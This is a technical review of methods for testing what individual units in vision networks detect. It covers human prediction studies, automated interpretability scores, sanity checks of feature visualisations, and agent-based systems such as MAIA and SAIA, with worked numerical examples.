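Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore replaced the participants with a program that compares images.

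The program uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images look. Let E⁺ be the strongly activating references, E⁻ the weakly activating ones, and s(q, E) the average similarity between a new photograph q and the images in E. If q⁺ is the photograph that excites the unit and q⁻ is the other one, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]}).

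Here σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5, and α sets how quickly the probability rises. Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating references and 0.3 to the others, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in curly brackets is then 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, and with α = 5 the probability is about 0.88. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such pairs.

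The program's scores correlated with people's scores at 0.80 for single units and 0.98 for whole networks. Because the human scores contain some noise, even a perfect program could have reached only about 0.82 for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, one of them InceptionV1. Tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. When the researchers applied the program to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, more accurate networks tended to have lower scores.

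The program predicts how well people do by comparing how images look, without estimating which feature excites the unit, so people may also be relying largely on overall resemblance. A snout detector whose top photographs all show dogs would get a high score, and so would a head detector with the same photographs. A high score means that the unit's strongest images look alike and differ from its weakest ones, but several names for the unit could fit those images.

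Other automatic measures have a similar limit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and how many distinct meanings they contain, then compares the results with people's judgements.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer visualisation methods may help people more than the older method from Olah's group. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 174 participants that tested MACO, a method from Fel and colleagues, and closely followed the procedure of Zimmermann's team. People who saw MACO's images were significantly more likely to choose correctly than those who saw the older method's images, who did not differ significantly from a control group. However, the units came from the output layer, where each unit is trained to recognise a given category. The result doesn't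 show that MACO would help with hidden units, when it is uncertain what they detect.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. They repeated it for two of the networks from 2023, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what activates it. Participants still scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, above the 50% expected from guessing.

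Colin's team attribute this to a process of elimination. The weakly activating references were still there, so participants could reject the photograph that resembled them and choose the other one. Some of Borowski's participants had described the same strategy. The original scores of 83% for the ResNet and 80% for the transformer therefore overstate what people had learned about the units. The ranking also reverses when each network is compared with its own baseline, with the transformer about 27 points above and the ResNet 23. Participants couldn't use this shortcut in the occlusion experiment because it showed no weakly activating references.

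Colin's team replaced the choice with two tasks that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants saw a MACO visualisation, nine strongly activating photographs and heat maps of where the feature appears in each. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph, while others described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis included 377 participants.

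People scored 86 at locating the features of a transformer trained to classify ImageNet, on a scale where 50 is chance, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size. They felt surest about their descriptions of features from DINOv2, one of the general-purpose models, but its features were the hardest to locate and produced the least agreement between descriptions. Studies that only ask people for their impressions may miss this kind of misplaced confidence. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, for example, 16 students rated whether neurons and features were interpretable, without having to predict anything.

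Locating a feature requires more precise knowledge than choosing a photograph, but it wouldn't show whether a unit detects a dog's head or just the snout. Many people asked to click on a head would click near its middle, which is close to the snout when the dog faces the camera. The written descriptions wouldn't show this either, because Colin and colleagues scored them by how well they matched small crops around the places with the strongest response, and "dog's head" and "dog's snout" would probably both match. They also measured how far people agreed with one another, but everyone can agree on the wrong name if the pictures suggest it. Since all participants saw photographs and visualisations together, the study also can't show what each contributed.

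Another way to check for shortcuts is to include an untrained network. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026) does this in an experiment where people match one group of 24 images to another group from the same end of a channel's ranking. If people succeed with the untrained network, they must be using simple properties that even random weights respond to, such as brightness or colour.

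*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) combines naming with prediction. It tested people on two features, one for bare branches and one for water. The 21 initial participants looked at five strongly activating photographs from a collection of bird pictures, with the level of activation marked on each part of the image, and wrote down what they thought the feature was. They then predicted low, medium or high activation for 16 parts of each of ten more photographs, five of which were random. In photographs of birds, both features are easy to mistake for a bird in its usual surroundings, and the marks help people avoid that mistake. Including random photographs also tests whether a name holds beyond the most strongly activating images. But participants needed 25 minutes on average for just these two features.

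However, studies that use more than the images that activate a unit most strongly don't have to be expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) cut the estimated cost of one such study, which compared five methods of writing explanations for vision neurons, from $108,000 to $720.

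## Does a feature visualisation show how the unit handles ordinary images?

A feature visualisation shows that a certain picture excites a unit, but something different might excite the unit in photographs. Researchers usually want to know about photographs, and they tend to assume that the same thing excites the unit in both. A unit receives input from hundreds of earlier units, and an optimised image could excite it through a combination of them that no photograph produces. The participants in the prediction experiments couldn't have noticed this, because they saw only the pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for it inside the network.

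### Following the picture through the network

Their sanity check uses the output units of InceptionV1 because we already know what each one should respond to. For the "cat" unit, the check works as follows.

1. Optimise an image to excite the unit, using the method of Olah's group.
2. Run the finished image through the network and record the activations in every layer.
3. Do the same with photographs of cats and of other categories.
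4. In each layer, measure how similar the activations are for a visualisation and a cat photograph, for two cat photographs, and for photographs of two different categories.

Cats have paws, whiskers and fur, so two photographs of cats should excite some of the same intermediate units. If the visualisation shows what makes the network recognise a cat in a photograph, it should excite many of those units too.

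The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the activations. With n activations and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an activation's ranks in the two images. Suppose four units have activations of 8, 5, 2 and 1 for a photograph and 90, 20, 30 and 5 for a visualisation. Only the middle two change places, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. The visualisation's much larger activations, which are typical of optimised images, make no difference.

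Geirhos and colleagues then rescale the result in each layer:

s = (ρ_visualisation − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different).

The score is 1 if the visualisation is as similar to photographs of its category as those photographs are to one another, and 0 if it is no more similar to them than photographs of another category are. For example, correlations of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4, in the order of the formula's first line, would give a score of 0.25.

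Comparing all 1,000 categories would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers drew ten at random and made ten visualisations for each. The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Where it was near 0, a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza would be. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

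Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in its colours and edges. But the low scores continue into layers that Olah's group describes as responding to parts of objects, where a visualisation of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images.

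### Could the pictures simply be unfamiliar?

Optimised images look unlike anything in ImageNet, and this alone might explain the low scores. To test this, the researchers computed new baselines from ImageNet-V2, which has the same categories as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for classifiers, and from NINCO, which contains only photographs of objects outside those categories. Through most of the network, photographs of the same NINCO category were still much more similar to one another than visualisations were to photographs of their category. So unfamiliarity doesn't explain the low scores, unless the visualisations are much further from ImageNet than the NINCO photographs are.

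The second possibility is plausible, because the most probable example of something can be very unusual. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, but almost every real sequence has between 550 and 650 heads. Zhou and colleagues argue that optimisation has the same problem, because it searches for the single best image, which in a space with so many dimensions can be unlike nearly all the images that excite the unit in practice. Bladon and Bent also warn that the strong effect of their optimised face doesn't mean the model treats it as a face in any everyday sense.

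### How much does a low score count against a visualisation?

Part of the gap may come from background and object position, which a visualisation is supposed to leave out. The check compares whole layers and treats the same channel at two positions as two separate values, so the largest layer has 802,816 values. Photographs of one category often share a background, such as a lawn or sofa, and have the object near the middle, both of which make them more similar to one another. A visualisation has no such background and may repeat the object all over the image.

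A perfect visualisation of a snout detector, for example, would show a snout on an empty background. Photographs of dogs also excite units for ears, legs and grass, so the visualisation would probably score lower than an image of a whole dog, even though the snout alone better shows what the unit detects.

A misleading visualisation can also pass the check. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that detects grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They therefore treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy visualisation. Neither passing nor failing would show whether a supposed head detector detects the head or something that comes with it.

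The check also covered only output units, one network and one way of making the images. The visualisation of a hidden unit such as mixed4b:409 might not score as badly, because that unit is much closer to the pixels and there are fewer layers in which the network can process the optimised image and a photograph differently. The curve detectors are an encouraging example, since photographs and drawings supported the name that their visualisations had suggested.

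For mixed4b:409, the check could compare how much each unit in mixed4a contributes to its activation on the visualisation and on photographs of dogs. The lawn in a photograph would have little effect on this comparison unless grass affects mixed4b:409, because units that respond to grass would otherwise contribute little. The visualisation would be a fair guide to how the unit handles the photographs if eye and snout units contributed most in both cases, but not if it relied on units that hardly contribute for any photograph.

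### Later checks and new methods

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the comparison with ordinary (Pearson) correlation, averaged over all layers, and conventional visualisations again did poorly. The paper proposes starting from a photograph instead of noise, and penalising the image if its activations in an early layer move away from those of the photograph. The resulting images were more similar to photographs of their category than those photographs were to one another.

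This success is partly due to the method's design, which starts with a real photograph and penalises activations that differ from the photograph's. But a very strong penalty gave lower scores in later layers than a moderate one, so staying close to the starting photograph can't fully explain the success.

Starting from a photograph also creates a new risk, because the process can add features that the photograph lacks. One photograph of an iguana inhibited the "school bus" unit, but when the researchers altered the photograph to amplify that unit, the result had features of a school bus. Someone who saw only the result might think the network had found something bus-like in the iguana. *Feature Accentuation* therefore shows the changes only in regions that contributed to the unit's activation in the original photograph.

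In a simpler test from 2025, Görgün and colleagues made images to excite the output units of a ResNet50 and had the same network classify them. It put only 21% of the images from the older wave-based method, and 29% of those from MACO, in the intended category. So most of these images excited another category's unit more than the one they were optimised to excite. VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs, reached 99.9%. The two older methods did better on a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, where they reached 60% and 66%.

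They also compared the activations that images of five dog breeds produced in the layer before the output. The activations for the wave-based images clustered at a single point, away from those for all the photographs. Images from another method, DeepInversion, fell among the photographs of the right breed, but were hard to recognise as dogs. So an image can produce activations similar to a photograph's and still be hard for people to understand.

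### What a maximum says about other values

Even an image that passed all these tests would give the value of f at only one point, and an image optimised to minimise the activation would add a second. Geirhos and colleagues ask how well anyone could predict the unit's activation on a new image from these two images and their activations.

If the activations range from 0 to 1, someone who always predicts 0.5, without seeing any visualisations, is never wrong by more than 0.5. According to the theorem, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error without strong assumptions about the unit.

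The proof uses a pair of functions. As a simplified example, suppose an image is a single pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1. One unit outputs 0 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The other rises steadily to 1 at a brightness of 0.5, then stays there. Both can have the same visualisations, with a black pixel for the minimum output and a white pixel for the maximum. But at a brightness of 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so any prediction based on the visualisations is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units.

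Knowing more about the unit could rule out one of the two functions. The paper covers ten levels of knowledge, from none to knowing that the unit's output never changes.

| What one knows about the unit | Can one predict its value, even roughly? | Can one predict whether the value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
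| The network learned from data by reducing its average error | No | No |
| Its value changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is made of flat pieces joined together | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixels get brighter | No | No |
| It curves only upwards (it is convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several pixels | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel | Yes | Yes |
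| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for a weighted sum of several pixels may be surprising, because the function is so simple, but a visualisation of it doesn't show which inputs matter more. Let x₁ measure how clearly a snout is visible and x₂ how clearly the eyes are, both from 0 to 1. One unit computes 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and another computes 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both are highest when the snout and eyes are fully visible and lowest when neither is visible at all, so they can have identical visualisations. But when only the snout is visible, and fully so, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

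### Two units with the same picture

The theorem also applies to units that respond to a second, unrelated thing. Let d(x) be a score for how clearly an image shows a dog's head, and c(x) a score for how clearly it shows the front of a car, both between 0 and 1. Unit A outputs the dog score, and unit B outputs the larger of that score and 0.9 times the car score:

A(x) = d(x)

B(x) = max(d(x), 0.9c(x))

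| Image | d | c | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect dog's head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect car front | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Half-hidden dog's head | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both units respond most strongly to the same image, a perfect dog's head, and least to a blank image. Unit A is a dog-head detector, while unit B is a mixture that responds to a clear car almost as strongly as to a clear dog. The sanity check can't distinguish them either, because the picture of a dog's head could activate the same earlier units as photographs of dogs.

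Optimisation might find a car for B, and rewarding diversity makes this more likely, as it did for mixed4e:55. But *Feature Accentuation* points out that conventional visualisation mostly produces similar-looking images, so a few runs could all give dogs.

Telling A from B requires measuring their activations on a picture of a car. The picture could be a new stimulus or a lower-ranked dataset example, since the top examples may all show dogs. Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorem extends to top dataset examples, because two simple functions can share their ten highest points and still differ greatly, even close to those points.

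### Are real units as bad as the worst case?

The theorem shows that a misleading unit can exist for any set of visualisations, but not how common such units are. Even the row for networks that learned from data places no limit on the data, so it doesn't show what training on ImageNet produces. Borowski and colleagues found that people do better than chance at predicting activations from visualisations. This is consistent with the theorem, because a person's guesses can be right for many units even if the same guesses would be wrong for others with the same visualisations.

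Geirhos and colleagues defend the theorem's relevance by pointing out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They leave open how often training produces such functions, and answering that would require a much better theory of what networks learn. InceptionV1 does contain mixed units similar to unit B, such as mixed4e:55, but the published cases don't show how common they are.

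If simple functions are easier to understand from their extremes, people should do better on units that behave more simply. Geirhos and colleagues checked this on 84 InceptionV1 units that people had already been tested on. They started the optimisation from photographs that strongly excite each unit and measured how sharply its direction turned from one step to the next. People scored higher on units with smaller turns at the start (a correlation of −0.36 between turning and score), but the link weakened over the full 512 steps. A second measure of simplicity had almost no correlation with scores (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

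### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploring but not for confirming, and advise always combining it with other methods, including dataset samples. Olah's group had also recommended the combination, and wrote in 2017 that visualisation alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The two groups therefore disagree more about how much evidence an optimised image provides than about how to use one.

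The visualisation of mixed4b:409 can suggest the name "dog head", but confirming that name requires measuring the unit's activations on images that could show it to be wrong. Another visualisation made the same way would add little, because it could miss the same things as the first.

The advice is stricter when someone else supplies the network. Geirhos and colleagues don't consider visualisations a reliable tool for outside auditors, because the network's makers could deliberately build it so that its visualisations are misleading about what its units do on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that top dataset examples can be manipulated.

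Dataset examples can also mislead even when nobody intends them to. Zhou and colleagues show that when strong activations are rare, the photographs that exceed an activation cut-off tend to exceed it only slightly. A small change in the cut-off can then replace many of them and make the unit seem to detect something else. A name that holds for only one cut-off needs further testing before anyone relies on it.

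## How well can the test be automated?

Studying InceptionV1's neurons by hand took Olah's group thousands of hours, and many newer networks are far larger. Researchers began by automating the naming of neurons. Network Dissection finds the annotated concept that best overlaps with a neuron's activations. MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of neurons, writes a phrase based on the images that most excite a neuron. The project page for a later system, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), describes such methods as tools for "one-shot hypothesis generation" rather than causal explanation. If all of a neuron's top photographs show dog heads, a captioner will probably write "dog heads", and it has no further step that could reveal that the neuron detects only snouts.

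To test a name, a program also has to derive a prediction from it, find or make images on which the prediction could fail, and measure the unit's activation on them.

### An agent that runs experiments

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues built a system called MAIA that does all of this (*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, 2024). It consists of GPT-4V, a model that accepts both text and images, and a set of tools that GPT-4V can call by writing short Python programs.

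1. Retrieve the 15 ImageNet images that excite the unit most, with the most active regions highlighted.
2. List several hypotheses about what excites the unit, some general and some specific.
3. Generate new images from text, or edit an image, to test the hypotheses.
4. Read the unit's activation on each image.
5. Revise the list and repeat, then write a description of the unit and a short label.

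MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes MAIA testing a unit whose top images showed people in formal dress and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA proposed that the unit responds to facial expressions, chins or neckties. In one experiment, it added a bow tie to an image of a face, and the unit's response rose. A bow tie should have made no difference if the unit depended only on the expression or the chin. The result therefore favours neckties, or more exactly something worn at the neck.

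A careful researcher would test a few more images before accepting that name. An editing model that adds a bow tie may also add a collar or a jacket, so the unit could be responding to formal clothes in general. An image of a suit with an open collar would help test this. The rise in activation also doesn't show whether the face matters. Suppose the activation is 2 for the face, 7 for the face with the bow tie, 3 for a bow tie lying on a table and 0 for an empty table. The interaction is then 7 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 2, so the response to the combination is greater than the sum of the responses to the face and the bow tie separately. MAIA's tools allow such tests, and Rott Shaham and colleagues mention comparing a bow tie on a pet with one on a child.

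MAIA may have been discouraged from learning from some results, because its instructions were for GPT-4V to update its hypotheses only if the activations were higher than in previous experiments. This probably keeps weak images from distracting it, but it is a poor rule for distinguishing a head detector from a snout detector. If a whole dog's head produces an activation of 10 and a snout alone then produces 10 too, that is strong evidence that the unit doesn't need the rest of the head, but under this rule GPT-4V wouldn't update its hypotheses.

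### How well MAIA's labels predict activations

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: the classifier ResNet-152, the vision transformer DINO, and the part of CLIP that processes images. MILAN labelled the same units. Eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of them using MAIA's tools. They needed a median of seven interactions per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

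For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for positive images, which should excite the unit if the label is right, and seven for neutral images, which should have little effect. The three sources of labels produced 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 chose the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it worst. The researchers then generated the images and averaged the unit's activations.

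On average, MAIA's labels predicted activations better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often about as well as the experts' labels. But the results differ greatly between layers. These are the averages for the last two of ResNet-152's four blocks.

| Source of labels | Third block, positive images | Third block, neutral images | Last block, positive images | Last block, neutral images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
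| MILAN | 1.28 | 0.72 | 5.41 | 2.04 |
| MAIA | 1.28 | 0.70 | 7.10 | 1.74 |
| Human experts | 2.59 | 0.58 | 7.89 | 1.99 |

MAIA clearly improved on MILAN in the last block. In the third block, though, its experiments seem to have added almost nothing, and the experts' labels separated positive from neutral images much better than MAIA's did. The experts labelled only about six of the 25 units in that block, so they may have had easier ones. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about using MAIA on a unit in the middle of a network, such as mixed4b:409.

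The evaluation is also poorly suited to distinguishing a head from a snout, because its neutral images are unrelated to the label. For the label "intricate masks", they include a red bus and a field of flowers. "Dog head" and "dog snout" would both pass, because either would produce positive images of dogs and neutral images without them. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly compares labelling procedures and is informative only if the labels lead to relevant prompts.

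### Units with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct label for most real units, so Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic ones. Each uses a detector that finds and outlines whatever a text prompt names, and the unit's activation is the detector's confidence that the concept is present. Some units respond to one concept, such as stripes, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another is also present.

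One unit of the third kind responds to a dog only if there is also a leash. InceptionV1 contains a similar unit in mixed4c. Its top images all show dogs on leashes, so it could be a dog detector, a leash detector or a unit that needs both. Showing the unit a dog without a leash and a leash without a dog would settle the question, and an agent that can generate images should be able to run both tests.

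People recruited online saw the correct label for a synthetic unit and two descriptions of it, and chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of trials and to the experts' in 53%, and preferred the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. These figures pool all three kinds of unit, so they don't show how often MAIA found the second condition. The comparison is also lenient. For the leash unit, people would easily choose "dogs" over "circular objects", even though "dogs" leaves out half of the correct label.

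Synthetic units may also be easier to name than real ones, because the detector can only find things that have a short name. Rott Shaham and colleagues say the detector can't imitate units that detect edges or a unit that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres.

A practical test gives better evidence that MAIA can separate a concept from something correlated with it. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on images of four dog breeds, each usually shown against a particular background. When they changed the pairings in the test images, the network classified 73.1% correctly. MAIA then examined 50 informative units and selected 22 that seemed to respond to one breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only these 22 units reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.9% for all 50 units and 70.5% for 22 chosen from the 50 at random.

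The dataset examples available to MAIA had the original correlation between breed and background, so it often generated its own images of all four breeds in different settings. Its instructions listed the breeds and the possible backgrounds, but not which background went with which breed. The list made the task easier because MAIA could look for a correlation between the two. The task was also easier because backgrounds are easier to replace in an image than snouts.

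### Where MAIA fell short

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested which of MAIA's tools mattered by limiting it to only dataset examples or only generated images. Both versions did worse on average than the full system. Replacing its image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, with DALL-E 3 improved the labels overall, though the choice of generator made little difference in DINO. On CLIP units, labels based on dataset examples alone gave an average of 2.34 on positive images and 1.90 on neutral ones, compared with 4.34 and 1.90 with DALL-E 3.

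MAIA's image tools often failed to follow instructions, especially for unusual edits such as replacing a person with a vase. MAIA was instructed to replace things instead of removing them, because removal worked badly. To test a dog-head unit, it would therefore have to replace the snout with something else, which raises the problems of choosing a filler.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also report confirmation bias and conclusions based on very few images. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated the unit more strongly than the dataset examples had, then gave the unit a label specific to that image without further testing. To limit this bias, MAIA could have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, describe the images. This helps with biased descriptions, but the original copy still decides which experiments to run and when to stop.

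A single generated image is weak evidence because two images from the same prompt can differ in many ways. Suppose a unit's activations on images from the same prompt have a standard deviation of 2. If we compare one image from each of two prompts, the difference in activation has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a difference of 3 could easily be chance. With ten images per prompt, the difference between the average activations has a standard deviation of about 0.9. MAIA could generate that many images but was not required to.

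### An agent that checks its own conclusion

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) added a compulsory check. Its agent, SAIA, studies a classifier's output for a known concept, such as "vase", and looks for other properties that raise or lower the score. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and begins with experiments like MAIA's. After it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten images that should score high and ten that should score low.

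Both sets show the concept, but only the images expected to score high have the proposed property. If SAIA concludes that the classifier relies on flowers to recognise vases, one set shows vases with flowers and the other shows vases without them. This is a much harder test than comparing a vase with a bus. If the average scores of the two sets aren't far enough apart, SAIA receives the images and scores, revises its conclusion and starts another round of experiments. It can run up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four.

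To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 artificial classifiers covering 18 kinds of known dependency. Each combines an object detector with a property detector. If the object is present without the property, the classifier reduces its score by an amount the researchers can set. For example, a bird classifier gives its full score only if the bird is on a beach.

The descriptions became more accurate over the rounds at predicting whether an image would score high or low, for both strong and weak dependencies. Their final accuracy was higher than that of a MILAN-style method, a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model, and the best of ten independent runs of such an agent. The comparison with ten runs suggests that the gain came from learning from failed predictions rather than from extra attempts alone.

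The gain looks smaller when the descriptions are compared with the correct answers. For strong dependencies, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the correct answer than the alternative in 59% to 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers that depend on two properties. Five require both, such as a detector of benches that are wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both properties for four of these, while the MAIA-style agent found only one property for four and never found both. The other five require only one of the two properties. SAIA found both for one of these and neither for three, and the MAIA-style agent again never found both. For a detector of benches that are either wooden or on a beach, SAIA's answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

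Li and colleagues suggest that the search probably stops once the agent has found one property. The same problem would arise for a mixed unit such as mixed4e:55, which responds to both cat faces and cars. Images generated from the label "cat faces" would excite it, and images without cats mostly would not, unless one showed a car. The check would pass, so the agent would have no reason to look for a second kind of stimulus.

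### When the image generator shares the correlation

A text-to-image model learns from photographs which things go together, so it may add a correlated feature that isn't in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. With few images of women in ties, it is hard to discover that a tie detector depends on the presence of a man.

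One experiment studied the problem by changing the prompts so that a set proportion of the people were men. SAIA found the dependency at every proportion tested, including all men, but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. It often worked around a bad image by editing a dataset example. In a separate experiment, half of the prompts were replaced with empty ones, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

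These results are encouraging, but a dog's snout may be harder to separate from its head than a tie is from a man. The words "man" and "woman" are common in captions, but few photographs show a snout without a head, so a generator asked for a snout alone will probably draw most of a dog. An agent should therefore check that each image contains what the test requires, as the vision-language model in BrainTRACE does.

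Li and colleagues also used photographs to check some of their conclusions about real networks. In the object detector YOLOv8, pedestrians scored 0.54 at crosswalks and 0.33 elsewhere in generated images, compared with 0.49 and 0.07 in photographs. For CLIP, teachers with and without a classroom background scored 0.22 and 0.17 in generated images, compared with 0.25 and 0.23 in photographs. Both effects had the same direction in the two kinds of image, but the generated images were a poor guide to their size.

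Ten rounds with SAIA cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. If testing a hidden unit took the same effort, two to four rounds for each of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons would cost less than $30,000 but take one machine about five months to a year and a half. Testing a hidden unit would probably take more rounds, because the agent would have to discover the main concept first.

### Generating images from the proposed name

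A cheaper approach is to give up the open-ended experiments and run one fixed test on every name. Ji and colleagues do this in the final step of Select-Hypothesize-Verify. After choosing a unit's top image crops, their method groups similar ones, and CLIP selects two phrases for each group from a fixed list. A text-to-image model then draws pictures from each phrase. The score for a phrase is its activation rate:

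activation rate = (generated images with f(x) > T) / (all generated images),

where T is the activation that only the top 1% of dataset images exceed.

The check can rule out a plausible name. For one unit in a ResNet-18, the method proposed "curly dense coat" and "small round beards", both from images that strongly activated the unit. The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat and 0.26 for the beards. Someone who saw only the top images would have had no obvious way to choose between the two names.

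But the pictures for "curly dense coat" probably show curly-haired dogs, so the rate of 0.98 could come from the dogs' heads. The test measures only whether images with the named thing excite the unit. It would be useful to compare them with images that have a similar texture but no dog, such as pictures of a curly rug.

Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86.3% for their method on a ResNet-50, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that also uses CLIP to name units. Part of this increase comes from discarding names. Their method calculates the average rate, removes the names below it and averages the rest. For example, if five names have rates of 100%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 30%, removing the two below the average of 70% raises the average to 90% without changing any name's rate.

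Without the verification step, the average was 72.9%, about 1.26 times CLIP-Dissect's. This is probably the fairer comparison of how well the methods propose names. The higher figure covers only names that passed the check, which is useful to someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one. But the check and the reported score use the same measure, so names that passed partly by luck also raise the average.

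The method also depends on whether the generator can produce the kind of image the network was trained on. The activation rate was 75.5% for a network trained on satellite images, compared with 84.4% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generator's pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label can be wrong even if every image that fits it excites the unit. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs, and a unit is active on exactly the 500 that show dog heads. "Poodle head" fits 50 of these, and "animal" fits 2,000 photographs, including all 500. How good each label looks depends on which of four common scores is used.

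- Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit.
- Recall is the share of images activating the unit that fit the label.
- IoU, counted here in images instead of pixels, is the number that do both divided by the number that do either.
- Cliff's delta takes one random image that fits the label and one that doesn't. It is the probability that the fitting image has the higher activation, minus the probability that it has the lower one.

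| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poodle head | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Animal | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Precision is perfect for "poodle head", the label that is too narrow. Cliff's delta hardly drops for it, because the other 450 dog heads are a small part of the images that don't fit the label. Recall is perfect for the label that is too broad. IoU falls for both labels. In 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed simple checks of this kind and showed that some scores don't reflect that a label is too broad or too narrow.

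The activation rate is a form of precision, so it can't show that a label is too narrow, and neither can MAIA's average on positive images. A person or model who judges a label by whether it fits the top images can miss that it is too broad, since "animal" fits twenty images of dog heads. MAIA's instructions asked for descriptions that were both selective and complete, but its evaluation mostly measured whether they were selective.

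Even a score that passes these checks can't distinguish two labels if the test images don't separate them. In the earlier invented dataset, 495 photographs showed complete dog heads, 5 showed heads with hidden snouts, and 5 showed snouts alone. For a pure snout detector, the wrong label "head" has an IoU of 495/505, or 0.98. Changing the images helps far more here than a better formula could. With five complete heads, five heads with hidden snouts, five lone snouts and five pictures of neither, the IoU of "head" drops to 5/15, or 0.33, while the IoU of "snout" stays at 1.

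### Top images and rank tests in 2026

Some recent studies still judge units from their top images alone. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied neurons whose activations closely match those of a neuron in an independently trained model. They gave GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with maps of where the activation was high, and asked whether the images showed a single coherent feature. For each network size, they tested five sets of 100 matched neurons and five sets of 100 others. As the networks grew, the share judged coherent rose for the matched neurons and fell for the others.

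This design suits their question, which is about groups of neurons. If GPT-5.4 tends to see themes that aren't there, as people did with BERT's sentences, the error should affect both groups, so it probably doesn't explain why they differ. Dravid and colleagues recommend reading the results as relative trends. The verdict on a single neuron is much weaker evidence, because twenty complete dog heads look coherent whether the neuron detects heads or snouts.

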